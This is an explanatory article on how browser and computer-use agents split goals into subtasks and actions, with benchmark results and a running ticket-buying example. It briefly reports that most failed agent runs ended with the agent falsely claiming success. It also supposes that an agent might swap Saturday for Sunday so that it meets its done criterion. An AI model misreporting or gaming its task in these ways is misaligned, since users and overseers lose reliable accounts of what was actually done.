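# Human-in-the-loop task decomposition for browser and computer-use agents

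## How browser and computer-use agents work with a person

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works in a web browser. Someone types a request in ordinary language, and the agent opens the pages, clicks the buttons and fills in the forms. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples, and OpenClaw is an open-source one.

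A browser or computer-use agent operates the computer itself, whereas a chatbot leaves that to the person. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, excludes systems that only give advice for a human to carry out, but includes those that write a script to drive the browser. Agents typically use the screen, mouse and keyboard, but not for every step. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a collection of long computer tasks for testing agents, the XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 78% of its action budget on code, programming interfaces and files, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 split its budget evenly between such operations and the visible interface.

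An invented request can serve as a running example: "Buy aquarium tickets for two adults and two children next Saturday, for under $150."

### The observe-and-act cycle

The agent works in a loop. It observes the screen, chooses one action, carries it out, and observes again to see what changed. Ning, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of WebAgents*, write the loop as two formulas. At step t the agent computes

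aₜ = f(T, sₜ, {a₁, …, aₜ₋₁})

Here T is the person's instruction, sₜ is what the agent observes of the page, the braces hold the actions it has already taken, and f is the AI model. The agent carries out aₜ, and the website S returns a new page:

sₜ₊₁ = S(aₜ)

The loop repeats until the agent has fulfilled the instruction or reached its step limit, which is 100 in most current tests.

In the aquarium case, sₜ might be a screenshot of the booking calendar and aₜ a click on Saturday. The next screenshot shows whether the date is highlighted. If a newsletter pop-up has covered the calendar, the agent closes the pop-up next. It can take this step without anyone having written it down in advance, which is its main practical difference from older office automation that replays a fixed script.

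A real ticket site is more complicated than the formulas suggest. The agent sees only part of the computer's state. As Sager and colleagues note, a screenshot shows the application in front, while the full state includes every running process. The second formula also assumes that the page changes only through the agent's actions. Many research systems share this assumption and take a screenshot only after their own actions, so they are poorly equipped to react to an email that arrives while they are working out what to do next. On a ticket site, other families can buy the last Saturday tickets while the agent is still reading the page.

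Most agents do more than run the loop. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical three-stage system. The first stage reads files and inspects windows without changing anything, and refuses requests it finds impossible. The second stage uses those findings to make a plan with milestones. The third stage runs the loop for up to 100 steps and ends by declaring success or failure. A declaration of success is a completion claim, meaning the agent's own statement that it has met the goal. The loop also leaves a trace, the record of the agent's actions, stated reasons and screenshots, which a person can read during the work or afterwards.

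### Goal, subtask and action

The loop produces one action at a time, such as a click, but people ask for whole tasks. It helps to distinguish three levels at which one can describe the same work.

The goal is what the person asked for, including preferences they never stated. The aquarium request gives the number of tickets, the day and a price limit, but not whether the family would rather go in the morning or would accept a ticket that includes a film they do not want to see. An agent that ignores these preferences can satisfy every word of the request and still miss the goal. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction. It defines the user's goal and a set of constraints as two separate inputs, and requires the agent to make progress on the goal without violating the constraints. "Under $150" is a constraint in this sense, so the agent fails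 if it buys the right tickets for $180 or if it stays under $150 but buys tickets for the wrong people.

A subtask is a part of the goal with its own result. For example, choosing a date and entry time results in a slot that the site has accepted. An action is a single operation on the interface, such as a click, a scroll or typed text. A subtask usually takes several actions. To choose the slot, the agent might open the calendar, move to the right week, click Saturday and pick a time. As a rough test, the parent would recognise progress if the agent stopped after a subtask, but would usually see only a slightly different screen if it stopped after a single action.

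The click on "Pay now" is a single action, just like the click that closes the pop-up, but it completes the purchase. Chen and colleagues observe that a small icon or checkbox in software can have disproportionately large consequences, and that a click is high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. The level at which the work is described is therefore a poor guide to how much is at stake, and a person who wants a say in what matters has to consider the small steps as well as the big ones.

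### Where a person can enter

In the two formulas, the person's only job is to write T, but in practice a person can take part at four points.

- Before work starts, the person states the goal and may settle the plan together with the agent, an arrangement known as co-planning. In the terms of the formula, this improves T before the loop begins.
- Before an action, the agent has already chosen aₜ but holds it back until the person agrees. This permission is an approval. It can cover a single action, such as the payment, or a whole proposed plan.
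- During work, the person can correct the agent, change the request or answer a question. The person can also take over, which means operating the browser directly and then handing it back. A parent might do this to type in a card number, so that the agent never handles it. Takeover has an awkward side: the parent's clicks change the page but do not appear in the agent's list of its own past actions, so the agent has to look at the page afresh instead of trusting its memory of it.
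- After the work, the person can inspect the result, by opening the tickets and reading the date. Such an inspection is a check. By this time the aquarium has the money.

The agent can also start the exchange, and it matters whether it is asking for information or permission. "Would you prefer the morning or the afternoon?" is a clarifying question, which asks for information the agent lacks. "May I pay now?" asks for permission. The parent can answer the clarifying question well without having decided to buy anything, and can grant permission without giving the agent any new facts.

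A person works alongside an agent by contributing to the task itself, which can mean shaping the plan, supplying facts or taking over the mouse. They permit an action by deciding whether the agent may do it, and they inspect a result by finding out whether it is right. The timing of their involvement doesn't determine which of these they are doing, and they can easily do one without the others. Suppose the agent has filled the basket, shows a total of $138, and asks to pay. A parent who says yes without opening the basket has permitted the payment but hasn't checked that the tickets are for the right Saturday. A parent who picked the date by hand has worked alongside the agent, but may have picked the wrong date. A parent who reads the finished tickets line by line has inspected the result, but too late to refuse the payment.

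*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions. It defines the task as including the objective, constraints, permissions and conditions for valid completion. Verification is separate and weighs evidence from the results and records against those requirements. A program, a human or another AI model can do the verifying, either while the agent works or afterwards. Other papers use terms less carefully. Some call a check a "confirmation", a word that many shopping sites also use on the button that takes the payment. The difference between checking and approving matters when interpreting the research, because an experiment on how often people approve gives little evidence about how well they would spot an error.

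Approval is also different from access. If the browser is already signed in to the aquarium's site with a saved card, the agent can spend money whether or not anyone has agreed to it. An approval step protects the parent only if the software blocks the action until the parent answers.

### What current agents can do

How much human involvement an agent needs depends partly on how capable it is, and has changed quickly. Three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, come up often. OSWorld consists of tasks in real desktop applications and scores the computer's final state. WebVoyager consists of tasks on live public websites. GAIA consists of questions that have short factual answers and require browsing, reading files and using other tools.

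The best-documented recent scores are for OSWorld-Verified, a corrected release of OSWorld. According to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, it has 369 tasks, or 361 without those that need Google Drive, and its maintainers run the agents themselves under consistent settings. Kumar and colleagues list scores of 86.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 83.4 for Claude Opus 5, against a human reference of 72.4. The human figure comes from the original 2024 benchmark, before the corrections, so the size of the gap is approximate, but there is little doubt that the models score higher. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), last updated on August 7, lists a system from the company Intelligence Indeed at 90.2%. This system adds its own software around a model and can write code as well as click.

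On the same leaderboard, the best score for a model working from the screen alone was 43.9% in July 2025, and models of that kind passed the human score in April 2026. Sager and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to 2024, report that humans succeed almost six times as often as agents.

An agent's score depends a good deal on the software around the model. Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus scores 73.3 in its standard setup, and Kumar and colleagues raised that to 82.9 with their three-stage system. A family buying tickets through a different product built on the same model may therefore get better or worse results.

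These tasks are short, though, and a typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* contains 108 workflows that take a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, working through an old reimbursement portal, matching receipts in the email inbox to bank charges, and recovering the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain. The agent can't resolve one inconsistency in the evidence without asking the user.

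When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the workflows, though it scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Agents lost track of stated constraints, missed information that arrived mid-task, guessed when they could have asked, and skipped the final verification. They seldom failed because they clicked in the wrong place.

Newer models do much better. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), updated on September 3, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%. These scores give partial credit, so they aren't directly comparable with the 20.6%. Workflows average about 27 checkpoints, and an agent earns points for each one it passes. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on that measure. Steel.dev's leaderboard also lists Fable 5.1 under the stricter measure, with 41.7% of workflows fully completed. That run used modified tasks and grading, so the apparent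 doubling since June is only a rough indication.

Agents with similar partial credit can also differ widely in how many workflows they complete. Simular's agent Sai, on the same leaderboard, has 73.0% partial credit, five points behind Fable 5.1, but completes only 28.25% of the workflows. For most errands the strict count is what matters, because an agent that chose the right aquarium and the right number of tickets but the wrong Saturday would pass most of its checkpoints and still fail the errand.

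Both OSWorld 2.0 leaderboards are already out of date because they predate Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9. Agents are getting faster as well as more accurate. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forty minutes is still long enough that a person is more likely to check in occasionally than to follow every step.

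Almost all of these scores measure the agent working alone. Only six of the 108 workflows in *OSWorld 2.0* are labeled as tasks in which the agent should consult the user, and in those six a language model simulates the user.

Some reasons for involving a person remain however high agents score. People have preferences they did not put in the request. The money and data belong to them, and Chen and colleagues write that a mistake in live software can become "a deleted file, a leaked secret, an unintended transfer". Agents also fail without reporting it. Most of the failed runs that Kumar and colleagues recorded ended with the agent claiming success.

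## Splitting a goal into subtasks

Decomposition divides a goal into subtasks that achieve the goal when done in a workable order. The subtasks and their order make up the plan. An agent can decompose the whole request before acting in the browser, or a little at a time as it encounters new pages. Some agents never decompose the request explicitly.

### What makes a good subtask

A good subtask has its own result, a done criterion that the agent can see on the screen, and few dependencies on other subtasks. A done criterion is a condition that shows the subtask is finished, such as a basket that lists four tickets. It should be visible because the screen is often the agent's only evidence of what its clicks achieved. Dependencies should be few because an error in one subtask carries over into every subtask that builds on it.

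To produce training data, Mondal and Wang (2026) turned this sort of advice into rules for an AI model in *JHiMA-WebRL*. They told the model to count a step as a subtask only if it leads to a noticeable change of page or a meaningful change in the state of the system. Setting three filters counts as one subtask, with a criterion that covers all three. Scrolling and hovering don't count, and no task may have more than five subtasks. Tasks had an average of 2.56 subtasks.

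A well-placed subtask boundary offers a chance to notice a failure before the agent builds on it. Splitting a task doesn't make it shorter, though, and errors accumulate over its length. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built MiniWeb, a set of 65 synthetic websites with 369 tasks that combine 37 basic skills, such as filtering a list with a slider. Ten agents completed an average of 62% of the tasks that needed only one skill. On tasks that needed n skills, their success rate was close to 0.62ⁿ, which is about 24% for three skills.

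The aquarium request splits fairly naturally into five subtasks:

| Subtask | Done criterion |
|---|---|
| Find the aquarium's own booking page | The page shows the aquarium's name and a way to choose dates |
| Choose an entry slot on Saturday | The booking summary shows Saturday's date and an entry time |
| Put the tickets in the basket | The basket lists two adult and two child tickets for that slot |
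| Reach the final total | The checkout page shows a total below $150, fees included |
| Pay | A confirmation page shows an order number, the date and four tickets |

Each row still depends on the one above it. But little information passes between rows, and it stays on the screen, so an agent that loses its place can reread the date and the basket. The fourth row is there because the price limit applies to the whole purchase, and a booking fee may not appear until checkout.

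A split into "buy the two adult tickets" and "buy the two child tickets" fails because the halves depend on each other in ways that neither done criterion captures, even though each half has its own result and ends on a confirmation page. If the 10:00 slot has three places left, the agent pays for both adults and then finds room for only one child. The family may also pay two booking fees. And if the adult tickets cost $90 and the child tickets $70, each purchase passes a check against $150 even though the total is $160.

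A vaguer split, such as "research the options", "pick the best one" and "make sure everything is right", fails sooner. No screen shows that the research is finished, so the agent has to stop at an arbitrary point or continue until it reaches its step limit.

### Written and unwritten plans

Ning and colleagues divide web agents by whether they have a separate decomposition step. In explicit planning, the agent breaks the instruction into subtasks and then generates actions to complete them one after another. In implicit planning, the model receives the instruction and the current page and goes straight to the next action. That is the plain observe-and-act loop. Explicit planning adds a written plan, d, to the loop's usual inputs of instruction, page and past actions:

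aₜ = f(T, sₜ, {a₁, …, aₜ₋₁}, d)

Writing a plan first and reasoning before each action differ less in practice than in theory. A model that reasons before each action may well work out that it needs a date first and tickets second, but unless the software saves this reasoning, the model has to work it out again on the next screen. A written plan persists from step to step, which helps the agent keep its place and lets a person read the plan before the agent acts, but the plan also persists when it turns out to be wrong.

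### The forms a plan can take

The simplest form of decomposition is a fixed list of subtasks that the agent writes before it acts. In JHiMA-WebRL, one model (the decomposer) runs only once, at the start, when it reads the instruction and the opening screenshot and writes an ordered list of subtasks. A second model (the actor) receives that list at every step and chooses the clicks. Plan-and-Act, a system from 2025, also separates the planner from the model that executes the plan, but Mondal and Wang note that it can replan while it runs. Ning and colleagues describe OS-Copilot, which writes its plan as a graph of the dependencies between subtasks so that it can run independent ones in parallel. This would gain almost nothing for the aquarium tickets, because hardly any of the subtasks are independent.

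A planner can also issue one instruction at a time, without deciding the later ones in advance. MiniWebAgent, built by Pham-Dinh and colleagues, works this way. Its planner receives the web address, the page's interactive elements and a screenshot, but it can't act on the page. It either sends a short instruction to an executor or declares the task done and gives a final answer. The executor can take up to 15 actions in the same browser, then reports what it did and whether the page changed. The planner looks at the new page and writes the next instruction. Agent-E, from 2024, similarly divides the work between a planner and a browser agent with a set of ready-made skills.

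An agent can also use its subtask list as memory. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *LiteGUI*, trained small models to write some reasoning, an updated subtask list and an action at every step. The model receives only the last three steps' screenshots, so the list has to record anything older that it still needs, such as which subtasks are complete and what an earlier page showed. The drawback is that the model carries any false entry into later steps. In one test, the task was to change a whole document to Times New Roman. A model with ordinary imitation training marked "Select all text" as complete without having selected the body of the document, then clicked the same toolbar button until its 15 steps ran out. The LiteGUI model pressed Ctrl+A, the status bar showed that all 736 words were selected, and it finished in five steps. Both models had listed a sensible subtask, and both could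 have checked on screen whether it was done.

### Searching a tree of subtasks

A list of subtasks cannot represent alternative strategies. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (Lobo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with a tree that has three kinds of node. An AND node is a subtask that succeeds only if all its children succeed. An OR node holds alternative strategies and succeeds as soon as one of them does. An ACTION node is a single browser operation at the end of a branch.

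Ordinary software stores the tree and selects the next node. It calls the AI model only for narrow jobs, such as proposing a node's children, judging whether a node has met its objective, or repairing one that failed. A person can step in at the same points and correct a subtask before the agent reaches it.

For the aquarium request, the root might be an AND node with three ordered children: choose a Saturday slot, add the tickets to the basket for under $150, and pay. The second child might be an OR node with two options, a family ticket or four single tickets.

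1. The software keeps a stack, a pile from which it always takes the top item. It takes the root off the stack and has the model expand it. It then puts the root back to inspect later, with the three children on top and the slot first.
2. The model expands the slot node into actions, and the software carries them out. After each action the model summarises what happened and removes or rewords any parts of the tree that the new page has made irrelevant. Once the actions are complete, it judges whether the slot node has met its objective.
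3. At the basket node, the model ranks the alternatives by how likely they are to work. The software puts only the best one on the stack, say the family ticket.
4. Suppose the family ticket is unavailable on Saturday. The action fails, so the software prunes it, along with any steps in that branch that were still waiting. If the branch has revisions left, the model tries to repair it by adding or changing children. If that doesn't work, the software prunes the whole branch and passes the failure up to the basket node.
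5. The basket node still has an untried child, so the search moves to the four single tickets. It doesn't repeat the slot subtask, which has already succeeded.
6. If the single tickets come to $168, the basket node has run out of alternatives. The model can propose a new one within the revision limit. Otherwise the software prunes the basket node, removes "pay" as well, and passes the failure to the root, which may get a repair of its own.

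One advantage of this order is that the agent cannot pay until the model judges that the basket node has succeeded. But pruning changes only the plan, not the website, so if the agent has already put a family ticket in the basket, a later step has to remove it.

Most of the benefit seems to come from repair. Lobo and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with repair and OR alternatives each switched on or off, on 40 easy and 60 hard Amazon shopping tasks. With both on, repair attempts rescued 44% of failed nodes on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones. With repair alone, the figures were 70% and 43%. Alternatives without repair scored 13.3% on the hard tasks, against 16.7% for a tree with neither. The trees had few OR nodes, averaging 0.6 or fewer. Lobo and colleagues conclude that the two mechanisms have complementary benefits, but this experiment supports only repair. Alternatives may well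 matter more in tasks with several real routes to the goal.

### Training a model to decompose

A general-purpose model can write a plan if the prompt asks for one. Examples for training a model specifically to plan are scarce, because recordings of computer use contain clicks and screenshots but seldom subtasks. Mondal and Wang had a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, read the instruction and every action and screenshot in existing recordings, then write the subtasks. This produced 76,396 examples, about 24,000 of them from the web, but no human verified the labels.

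They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, the decomposer and the actor, to imitate these examples. The stronger model could see the whole recording when it wrote the subtasks, but the decomposer has to predict them from only the instruction and the opening screenshot, so it is learning to describe pages it hasn't seen.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the models try tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For each of 647 tasks the decomposer wrote three plans, and the actor attempted each plan seven times. Every attempt earned a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The score of plan i is the average over its seven attempts:

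Sᵢ = (Rᵢ₁ + … + Rᵢ₇) / 7

Training credits the decomposer for plan i with Sᵢ minus the average score of the three plans. It credits the actor for attempt j at that plan with Rᵢⱼ − Sᵢ, so each attempt is compared only with others that followed the same plan.

Suppose three plans are attempted seven times each and succeed five, two and two times. Their scores are 0.71, 0.29 and 0.29, with an average of 0.43. The decomposer gets +0.29 for the best plan and −0.14 for each of the others. The actor gets +0.29 for a success under the best plan but +0.71 for a success under either of the others, where successes are rarer. This neatly separates planning from execution, but it is coarse, since every word of a plan receives the same credit and the scores don't show which subtask was bad.

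The resulting pair of models completed 37.2% of the 154 tasks in WebArena-Lite-v2, which uses self-hosted websites including shops, a forum and a map. A single 32-billion-parameter model, which Mondal and Wang trained on the same tasks and tested in the same way, completed 24.0%. The 13-point gap is the paper's headline result, but it is weak evidence about decomposition because the two systems differ in many other ways. The larger model's original developers also report 44.2% for it under their own test conditions, before this extra training.

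The more informative comparison is with an actor trained without a decomposer. The actor alone scored 34.9% or 35.2%, depending on the number of attempts per task, so the decomposer added 2.0 to 2.3 points, or about three tasks out of 154. Mondal and Wang acknowledge that differences of this size could partly reflect variation between runs. If a decomposer is used, training it jointly with the actor appears to matter. When they trained the actor by reinforcement learning and kept the decomposer frozen, the pair scored 33.4%, below the 35.1% it had reached from imitation alone.

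The share of subtasks the agent completed separated successful runs from failed ones fairly well, with a score of 0.838 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the score was already 0.836 before reinforcement learning, so that stage hardly changed how well the subtasks tracked progress.

Wu and colleagues reward the plan directly instead of waiting to see whether the task succeeds. A larger model grades each subtask list on whether it is relevant and adapts to the situation, matches the screenshots, divides the goal into pieces of a suitable size, and is consistent with progress so far. If the agent is stuck, the list gets a low grade unless it identifies the problem and includes a way out. Adding this reward raised a 2-billion-parameter model's success rate on OSWorld from 11.84% to 13.24%. A separate change, which gave credit for any valid action instead of one prescribed click,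 added more than five percentage points. For a model this small, choosing good actions seems to be a bigger problem than planning.

### Does a written plan improve success?

Many systems with planners beat systems without them, but most of these comparisons also change the model, the training or the tools. The table below includes only comparisons that use the same underlying model, and shows the share of tasks completed in each case.

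| Source and model | Test | No planner | With planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham-Dinh and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | MiniWeb, unseen sites | 38.7% | 45.2% |
| | WebArena-Lite | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| | WebVoyager | 45.5% | 59.9% |
| | Online-Mind2Web | 17.9% | 21.8% |
| Mondal and Wang, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | WebArena-Lite-v2 | 34.9–35.2% | 37.2% |
| Lobo and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amazon shopping | 42.7% | 54.7% |
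| | WebArena | 31% | 53% |

The MiniWebAgent rows are the cleanest test because neither the planner nor the executor had any special training. The planner helped on all four sets of tasks, but the gain was large only on WebVoyager. Pham-Dinh and colleagues think the long searches for information there benefit from being split up. The other three gains are between one and two times the standard error of the scores. The planner also looks at the page again before each instruction, so the result is evidence for repeated planning more than for a list written in advance.

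By contrast, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) found no gain from a Plan-and-Act arrangement with the open model gpt-oss-120b. An external planner wrote the next several actions and described how the executor could tell success from failure, which is effectively a done criterion. On WebArena-Lite, the agent scored 38.8% both with and without the planner.

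The exact tie on WebArena-Lite may be a copying error, because the planner's three scores, at different computing budgets, all match to the decimal the scores the paper reports elsewhere for the agent without a planner. On GoBrowse, a set of shorter tasks, one table lists 83.3% without the planner and 82.4% with it, while another lists 83.3% with it. Neither benchmark shows a benefit from the planner, but the WebArena-Lite result is weak evidence by itself. Lee and colleagues also tried putting more effort into the plan by having the model write eight candidates and merge them over two rounds. This agent scored 35.2%, lower than the agent that simply took one action at a time.

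StructuredAgent has the largest gains in the table but the least controlled comparison, because the baseline is a plain agent that works from its action history, while StructuredAgent also summarises pages, checks completion and repairs failures. AgentOccam, an earlier agent, plans with a tree but leaves the model to manage it. It scored 44.7% on the Amazon tasks, only two points above the plain agent and ten below StructuredAgent. At least on those tasks, having a plan mattered less than having a good way to handle failures in it.

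StructuredAgent's advantage over AgentOccam also depends on the task and the model. The two scored within 1.5 points of each other on the simpler WebVoyager tasks. On 255 difficult WebArena tasks, StructuredAgent led by 35.7% to 27.8%, but both scored zero on the 48 that involved more than one site. With Kimi-k2 as the underlying model, StructuredAgent had no overall advantage, which Lobo and colleagues attribute to that model's weaker decompositions.

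The strongest evidence for using a planner comes from Pham-Dinh and colleagues, who trained their executor on single skills. Without the planner, training raised the executor's success on single-skill tasks from 55.3% to 80.3% but lowered its success on WebVoyager from 45.5% to 32.8%, because it had learned to do one thing and stop. When the planner gave it one instruction after another, the same trained executor reached 65.5% on WebVoyager, almost 33 points higher, because the planner split long tasks into the short ones the executor had practised.

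Explicit plans therefore improve success most in long tasks with several constraints, and with executors that handle short instructions better than long ones. Elsewhere they raise the success rate by a few points or not at all. None of these comparisons used a model near the top of the OSWorld leaderboards, and such a model may keep track of five subtasks without writing them down.

Planning isn't always the bottleneck, either. In *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Agent-E and two other browser agents running GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 54.7% on 100 tasks from a corrected version of WebArena. An agent with the same model but with web search and clean page text as well as browser tools scored 74.0%. That 19.3-point difference is bigger than the difference most of the planners in the table made.

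A written plan can be useful even when it doesn't raise the success rate, because it makes failures easier to locate. Lobo and colleagues took 15 tasks that both StructuredAgent and AgentOccam had failed and asked two AI judges which agent's record led to the better diagnosis. The judges preferred StructuredAgent's record in 75% and 82% of cases. Since no people judged the records, the result only suggests that StructuredAgent's would also help a person work out why a task failed.

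### Plans made before seeing the site

A plan written from the request alone, or from the opening page, is partly a guess about how the site works. The five aquarium subtasks assume that the visitor picks a date and then adds tickets. On some sites, the visitor has to choose a ticket type before seeing the dates on which it is valid. Other sites send visitors to an outside seller or require an account. A different order does little harm if the plan describes results, since the agent can get "a slot on Saturday" in either order. It does more harm if the plan describes operations, because "Click the calendar at the top of the page" sends the agent looking for something that may not exist. An actor that receives the list at every step gets the same bad instruction each time.

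Some surprises affect the goal itself. If Saturday has sold out, rearranging the five subtasks won't get the tickets. A fixed list doesn't cover this case, and an agent trying to complete the list may pick Sunday so that it can meet the next done criterion.

Mondal and Wang name the inability to revise the plan as a limitation of their system, but they didn't measure how often it caused failures. The closest measurement comes from the repair experiment with StructuredAgent. Without repair, the agent recovered none of its failed nodes, but with repair it recovered more than a third, even on the hard tasks. The repairs were small, leaving between 88% and 96% of the plan intact on those tasks. Most of an early plan can remain usable if the agent can change the few parts that don't work on the site.

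## Turning a subtask into actions

"Choose an entry slot on Saturday" describes a result, so the agent still has to work out where to click. Suppose the coming Saturday is the 12th and the booking page's date field opens a small calendar, called a date picker. The agent has to observe the calendar, propose an action, locate the target on the screen and verify that the click had the intended effect.

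### What the agent observes

An agent can observe a page as a screenshot, as text, or as both. The text often comes from the accessibility tree, a list of the page's buttons, fields and labels that browsers prepare for screen readers. In the screenshot, Saturday is a small square with "12" in it, while the tree might list it as "button, Saturday 12, available", with a number the agent can use to refer to it.

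*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave models 2,910 short tasks, each built around one kind of web control, and varied what the models received. The table shows the results for date and time controls, averaged over six models.

| Format | What the model receives | How it points to Saturday | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | Screenshot and tree | Element number | 76.2% |
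| Set-of-Marks | Screenshot with numbered labels drawn on the controls | Label number | 65.8% |
| Pixel | Screenshot only | Screen coordinates | 59.4% |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot and page structure, with extra tools | Mostly element number | 83.4% |

The Browser-Use result isn't strictly comparable, because that framework can take four actions per turn and the others only one. The averages also combine very different results from different models. Across all controls, GPT-5 mini fell from 83.1% with the tree to 48.9% with pixels, while GPT-5.4 did slightly better with pixels. On moderately cluttered pages, however, GPT-5.4 scored 82.3% with the tree and 72.6% with pixels, and a ticket page full of banners is probably closer to those pages.

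Kim and colleagues note that text cleaned up for reading often loses buttons and input fields, so an agent could learn the aquarium's opening hours from it but not operate the calendar. When they gave an agent both clean text and accessibility trees, it kept consulting the same page in both forms, and its model cost on navigation tasks was about double that of ordinary browser agents.

The page structure can also be out of date. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 42 cases from live websites in which a clock, ticker or counter had changed after the structure was captured but before the screenshot was taken. On a wider set of examples, four open models read such values from a screenshot alone with at least 94% accuracy. Given both the screenshot and the structure, they reported the outdated value in 38% to 88% of the 42 cases. Human annotators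 shown conflicts between the screen and the structure followed the structure only 3% of the time.

### From a proposed action to a click

The model only proposes actions, and the software around it, known as the harness, carries them out in the browser. The right action depends on what the calendar is showing. If it has opened on the wrong month, the square marked "12" is a different day, and the agent should click the arrow to change the month. *MobiFlow* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, includes a rule in its prompt that the agent must confirm the month before clicking a matching number.

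Grounding is the step that links "Saturday the 12th" to a place or element on the screen. An agent that names an element depends on the page structure being right, whereas one that gives coordinates depends on locating the target accurately. Zhang and colleagues varied only the output format of one small model, on pages where the structure contradicted the screen. The model followed the false structure 11% of the time when it gave coordinates and 98% of the time when it named the element by its text. But when the screen and structure agreed, coordinates were the least accurate format, with an error rate of 43%.

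Websites can avoid the problem by giving agents more direct controls. In *CI4A*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) rebuilt test websites so that an agent could pass a date to the picker's "setValue" function without opening the calendar. Their agent completed 86.3% of 182 tasks, compared with 70.3% for the best agent without such functions. But a site's developers have to add these functions, and the aquarium's may never do so.

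A click can land in the wrong place even when the model locates its target accurately. Han (2026) found in *WebFovea* that a mismatch in image scaling placed every click at three quarters of its intended coordinates, although the model was accurate to within a few pixels. A click meant for a Saturday on a calendar at (800, 600) would land at (600, 450), quite possibly on another date. Correcting the scaling, along with some other faults, raised success from 8 to 20 of 24 tasks.

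### Verifying the effect

After a click, WebFovea checks whether the page's address, text length, scroll position or other features have changed. If none have, it sends the model a note naming the element under the click. This catches a click on empty space, but not a click on Sunday instead of Saturday, because that also changes the page. For text fields, WebFovea also reads back the value, which is a better test because it shows what the field now contains.

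In the date picker, the agent can check for the highlighted square and the date in the field. It should then check the booking summary, where the subtask's done criterion applies. Some pickers discard the selection unless the user presses "Apply", and ComponentBench gives credit only for selections the agent has committed this way.

The feedback can be wrong. An early version of WebFovea monitored only the main page, so it reported "no detectable change" after successful clicks inside an embedded frame. The model then abandoned an action that had worked. An aquarium website that embeds another company's booking calendar could cause the same error.

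### Magentic-UI's Orchestrator loop

Once the click has taken effect, something has to decide whether the subtask is finished. In Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, this is the job of the Orchestrator, an AI model that directs several other agents. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe its plan as a list of n steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent assigned to it. After the person accepts the plan, the Orchestrator keeps the index i of the current step and repeats this procedure:

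1. It writes a progress ledger, a short structured record of the current step. The ledger covers whether the plan needs to change, whether the step is complete, and which agent should act next with what instruction.
2. If the plan needs to change, the Orchestrator writes a new one, asks the person to approve it, and starts the next round.
3. If the plan still holds and the step is complete, it adds one to i. If i now exceeds n, it gives its final answer and stops.
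4. Otherwise it sends the instruction to the agent named in the ledger, and the next round begins with that agent's report.

In the aquarium case, the first ledger for the date step might list the step as incomplete and include an instruction for WebSurfer, the browser agent, to select Saturday the 12th. WebSurfer can take several actions per request, and it returns a list of them with a screenshot of the final page. If the date is selected but no entry time is, the next ledger leaves i unchanged and includes an instruction to pick a time. Once both are selected, i advances and the Orchestrator sends the instruction from the same ledger, so that instruction must already be about the tickets. If Saturday is greyed out, the Orchestrator replans.

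The index i counts the steps the model has judged complete. If the Orchestrator misreads Sunday as Saturday, i still advances, and the agent puts four tickets for the wrong day in the basket.

The person appears in this loop as an agent called UserProxy. The Orchestrator chooses among agents by reading a description of each. According to UserProxy's description, a person can clarify the task, use the shared browser, and solve CAPTCHAs, but the Orchestrator should try the other agents first. The system therefore needs no separate procedure for asking for help. The Orchestrator can assign "sign in to the membership account" to UserProxy just as it assigns the calendar to WebSurfer, and the reply comes back through the same channel. The person still has powers that the other agents lack, such as pausing the work and refusing an action that the system's action guards have held back.

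### Three kinds of error

If the family ends up with the wrong date, the agent may have made one of three errors:

- It pursued the wrong subtask, for example by choosing the start date of an annual membership. Every click may have been accurate.
- It had the right subtask but took the wrong action, such as clicking "12" in the wrong month or closing the calendar without pressing "Apply".
- It chose the right action but hit the wrong target. It meant to click Saturday and hit Sunday, or it used an identical date picker for another event on the same page.

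The remedies differ. A better plan doesn't correct a misplaced click, and better aim only gets an agent to the wrong membership page faster.

ComponentBench isolates the second and third errors because it gives the agent its subtask. Of 8,864 failed attempts, Guan and colleagues attributed 11.6% to a missing commit or confirmation and 11.2% to a wrong target. Larger shares came from misadjusting sliders and similar controls (20.2%) and from losing an open menu or selection before finishing (19.9%). Only 3.6% involved misunderstanding which value to enter. But these proportions depend on how failures are classified. When an AI model labelled one agent's failures, it attributed 31.6% to wrong targets.

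A harder case to diagnose is a log that contains "Selected Saturday 12" when the screen shows Sunday 13. The log entry may record only what the model intended, in which case the click missed. The entry may also come from outdated page structure. Or the click may have worked, but the agent took its screenshot before the page finished updating. An agent can click Saturday without Saturday being selected. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes claims about actions from claims about outcomes, and recommends linking each outcome claim to the action that verified it.

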